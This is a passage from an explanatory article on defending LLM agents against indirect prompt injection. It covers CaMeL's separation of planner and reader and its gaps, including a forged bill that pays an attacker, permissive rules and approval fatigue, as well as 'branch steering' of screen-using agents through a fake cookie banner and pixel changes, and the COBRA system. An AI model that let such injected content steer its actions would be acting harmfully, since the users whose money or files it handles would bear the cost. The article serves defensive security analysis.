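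Some attacks need no instruction. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and an attacker has changed the account number on it. The agent's plan matches the user's request, and the bill contains no suspicious sentence for a detector to find. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, PIGuard passed a forged bill unchanged and the agent paid the attacker. CaMeL can label the account number as untrusted, but the number on a genuine bill comes from the same kind of file. A rule based only on the number's source therefore has to block both bills, allow both, or ask the user.

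The rules are also easy to get wrong. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment according to the landlord's notice. CaMeL's program used the reader's answer without checking it, so a false notice could change the payment. The failure seems to come from missing or permissive rules, although the paper concludes that CaMeL doesn't track such values closely enough. Tracking them is a central part of the design, and Ma and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on banking tasks when they used the rules published with CaMeL. Missing or permissive rules are still a practical problem, because every company that uses CaMeL has to write and update rules for its own software.

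Asking the user for approval leaves the decision to someone who may not be paying attention. People who have to approve many harmless actions tend to start approving everything, a risk the CaMeL paper acknowledges. Stricter rules can make this worse because they produce more questions. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Approval is harder through a voice assistant, where the user can't easily inspect a long email, and even a careful reader won't notice invisible characters.

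### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL's rules work best when each tool has a clear meaning. An interpreter can check the recipient of an email, but it has much less to check when an agent operates a computer by clicking on the screen. The same click can close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

Foerster and colleagues adapted the separation to such agents. Their planner has no access to the screen, so it writes a program with a branch for each situation it predicts. For example, one branch might close a cookie banner, if one is visible, before continuing. A reader that processes screenshots then identifies which situation applies. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models,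 and some small open models did better than before.

The attacker can't add a branch to the plan, but may be able to choose which one runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement looks like a cookie banner, so the reader reports a banner. The agent then follows its plan and clicks on the advertisement, which opens the attacker's website.

Foerster and colleagues considered two checks on the reader and built an attack for each. The first check compares the screenshot with the page's underlying code. The fake banner gets around it because the attacker also writes the advertisement's code. The second check asks another vision model whether the reader's answer is right, but small changes to the advertisement's pixels can make the reader give an answer that this model accepts. They expect any defence of this kind to work only some of the time, so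 the designer is again adding detectors.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a system that tries to restore firm rules by checking the requests that the computer sends to websites and other services. These requests often have a fixed meaning even when the clicks that trigger them don't. COBRA can tell apart operations on the same website if someone has approved a map of the site. It can't judge free text inside an otherwise valid request, and it doesn't yet cover programs that work without such requests.

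Published work covers CaMeL's performance on benchmarks much more than its everyday use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes changes for companies, such as replacing the interpreter's version of Python with a simpler language that is easier to verify, but it doesn't report a deployment.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

CaMeL's security does not depend on its two models having different weaknesses. The planner and the reader could be copies of the same model, and the guarantee would still hold, because the attacker's text never reaches the planner. The correlation between breaches, which is so important for filters, is therefore irrelevant here. Willison notes that the reader can even be a small model running on the user's own computer. A small model may be easier to fool, but CaMeL is already designed to limit the damage from a fooled reader by giving it no tools and checking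 where its answers go.

A detector protects the agent only against attacks it recognises. Willison applies a strict security standard, under which a detector that catches 99% of attacks is a failure. A company might reasonably accept a lower standard for an assistant that can do little harm. For an assistant that can send money or private files, separating the models' roles justifies much more confidence than adding a detector, if the task can be planned in advance and the rules are sound.

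The same approach does not stop jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the text itself is harmful. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so a pupil who asks the homework assistant for a play containing the full solution would be instructing the planner directly. If the planner passed the writing to the reader, the reader could produce the solution without any tools. The interpreter would then show it to the pupil, who is allowed to receive the assistant's answers. CaMeL's labels record where text came from and who may read it, but not whether it contains a solution. To block solutions, the system would have to judge what the text means, as the filters around a chat model do.

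A designer can avoid this only by limiting what the system can write. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer service chatbot that only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order. Nobody can make it write forbidden text, because it writes no text of its own. A homework assistant that chose from a list of prepared hints would be just as safe, but it couldn't help with an exercise its designers hadn't anticipated.
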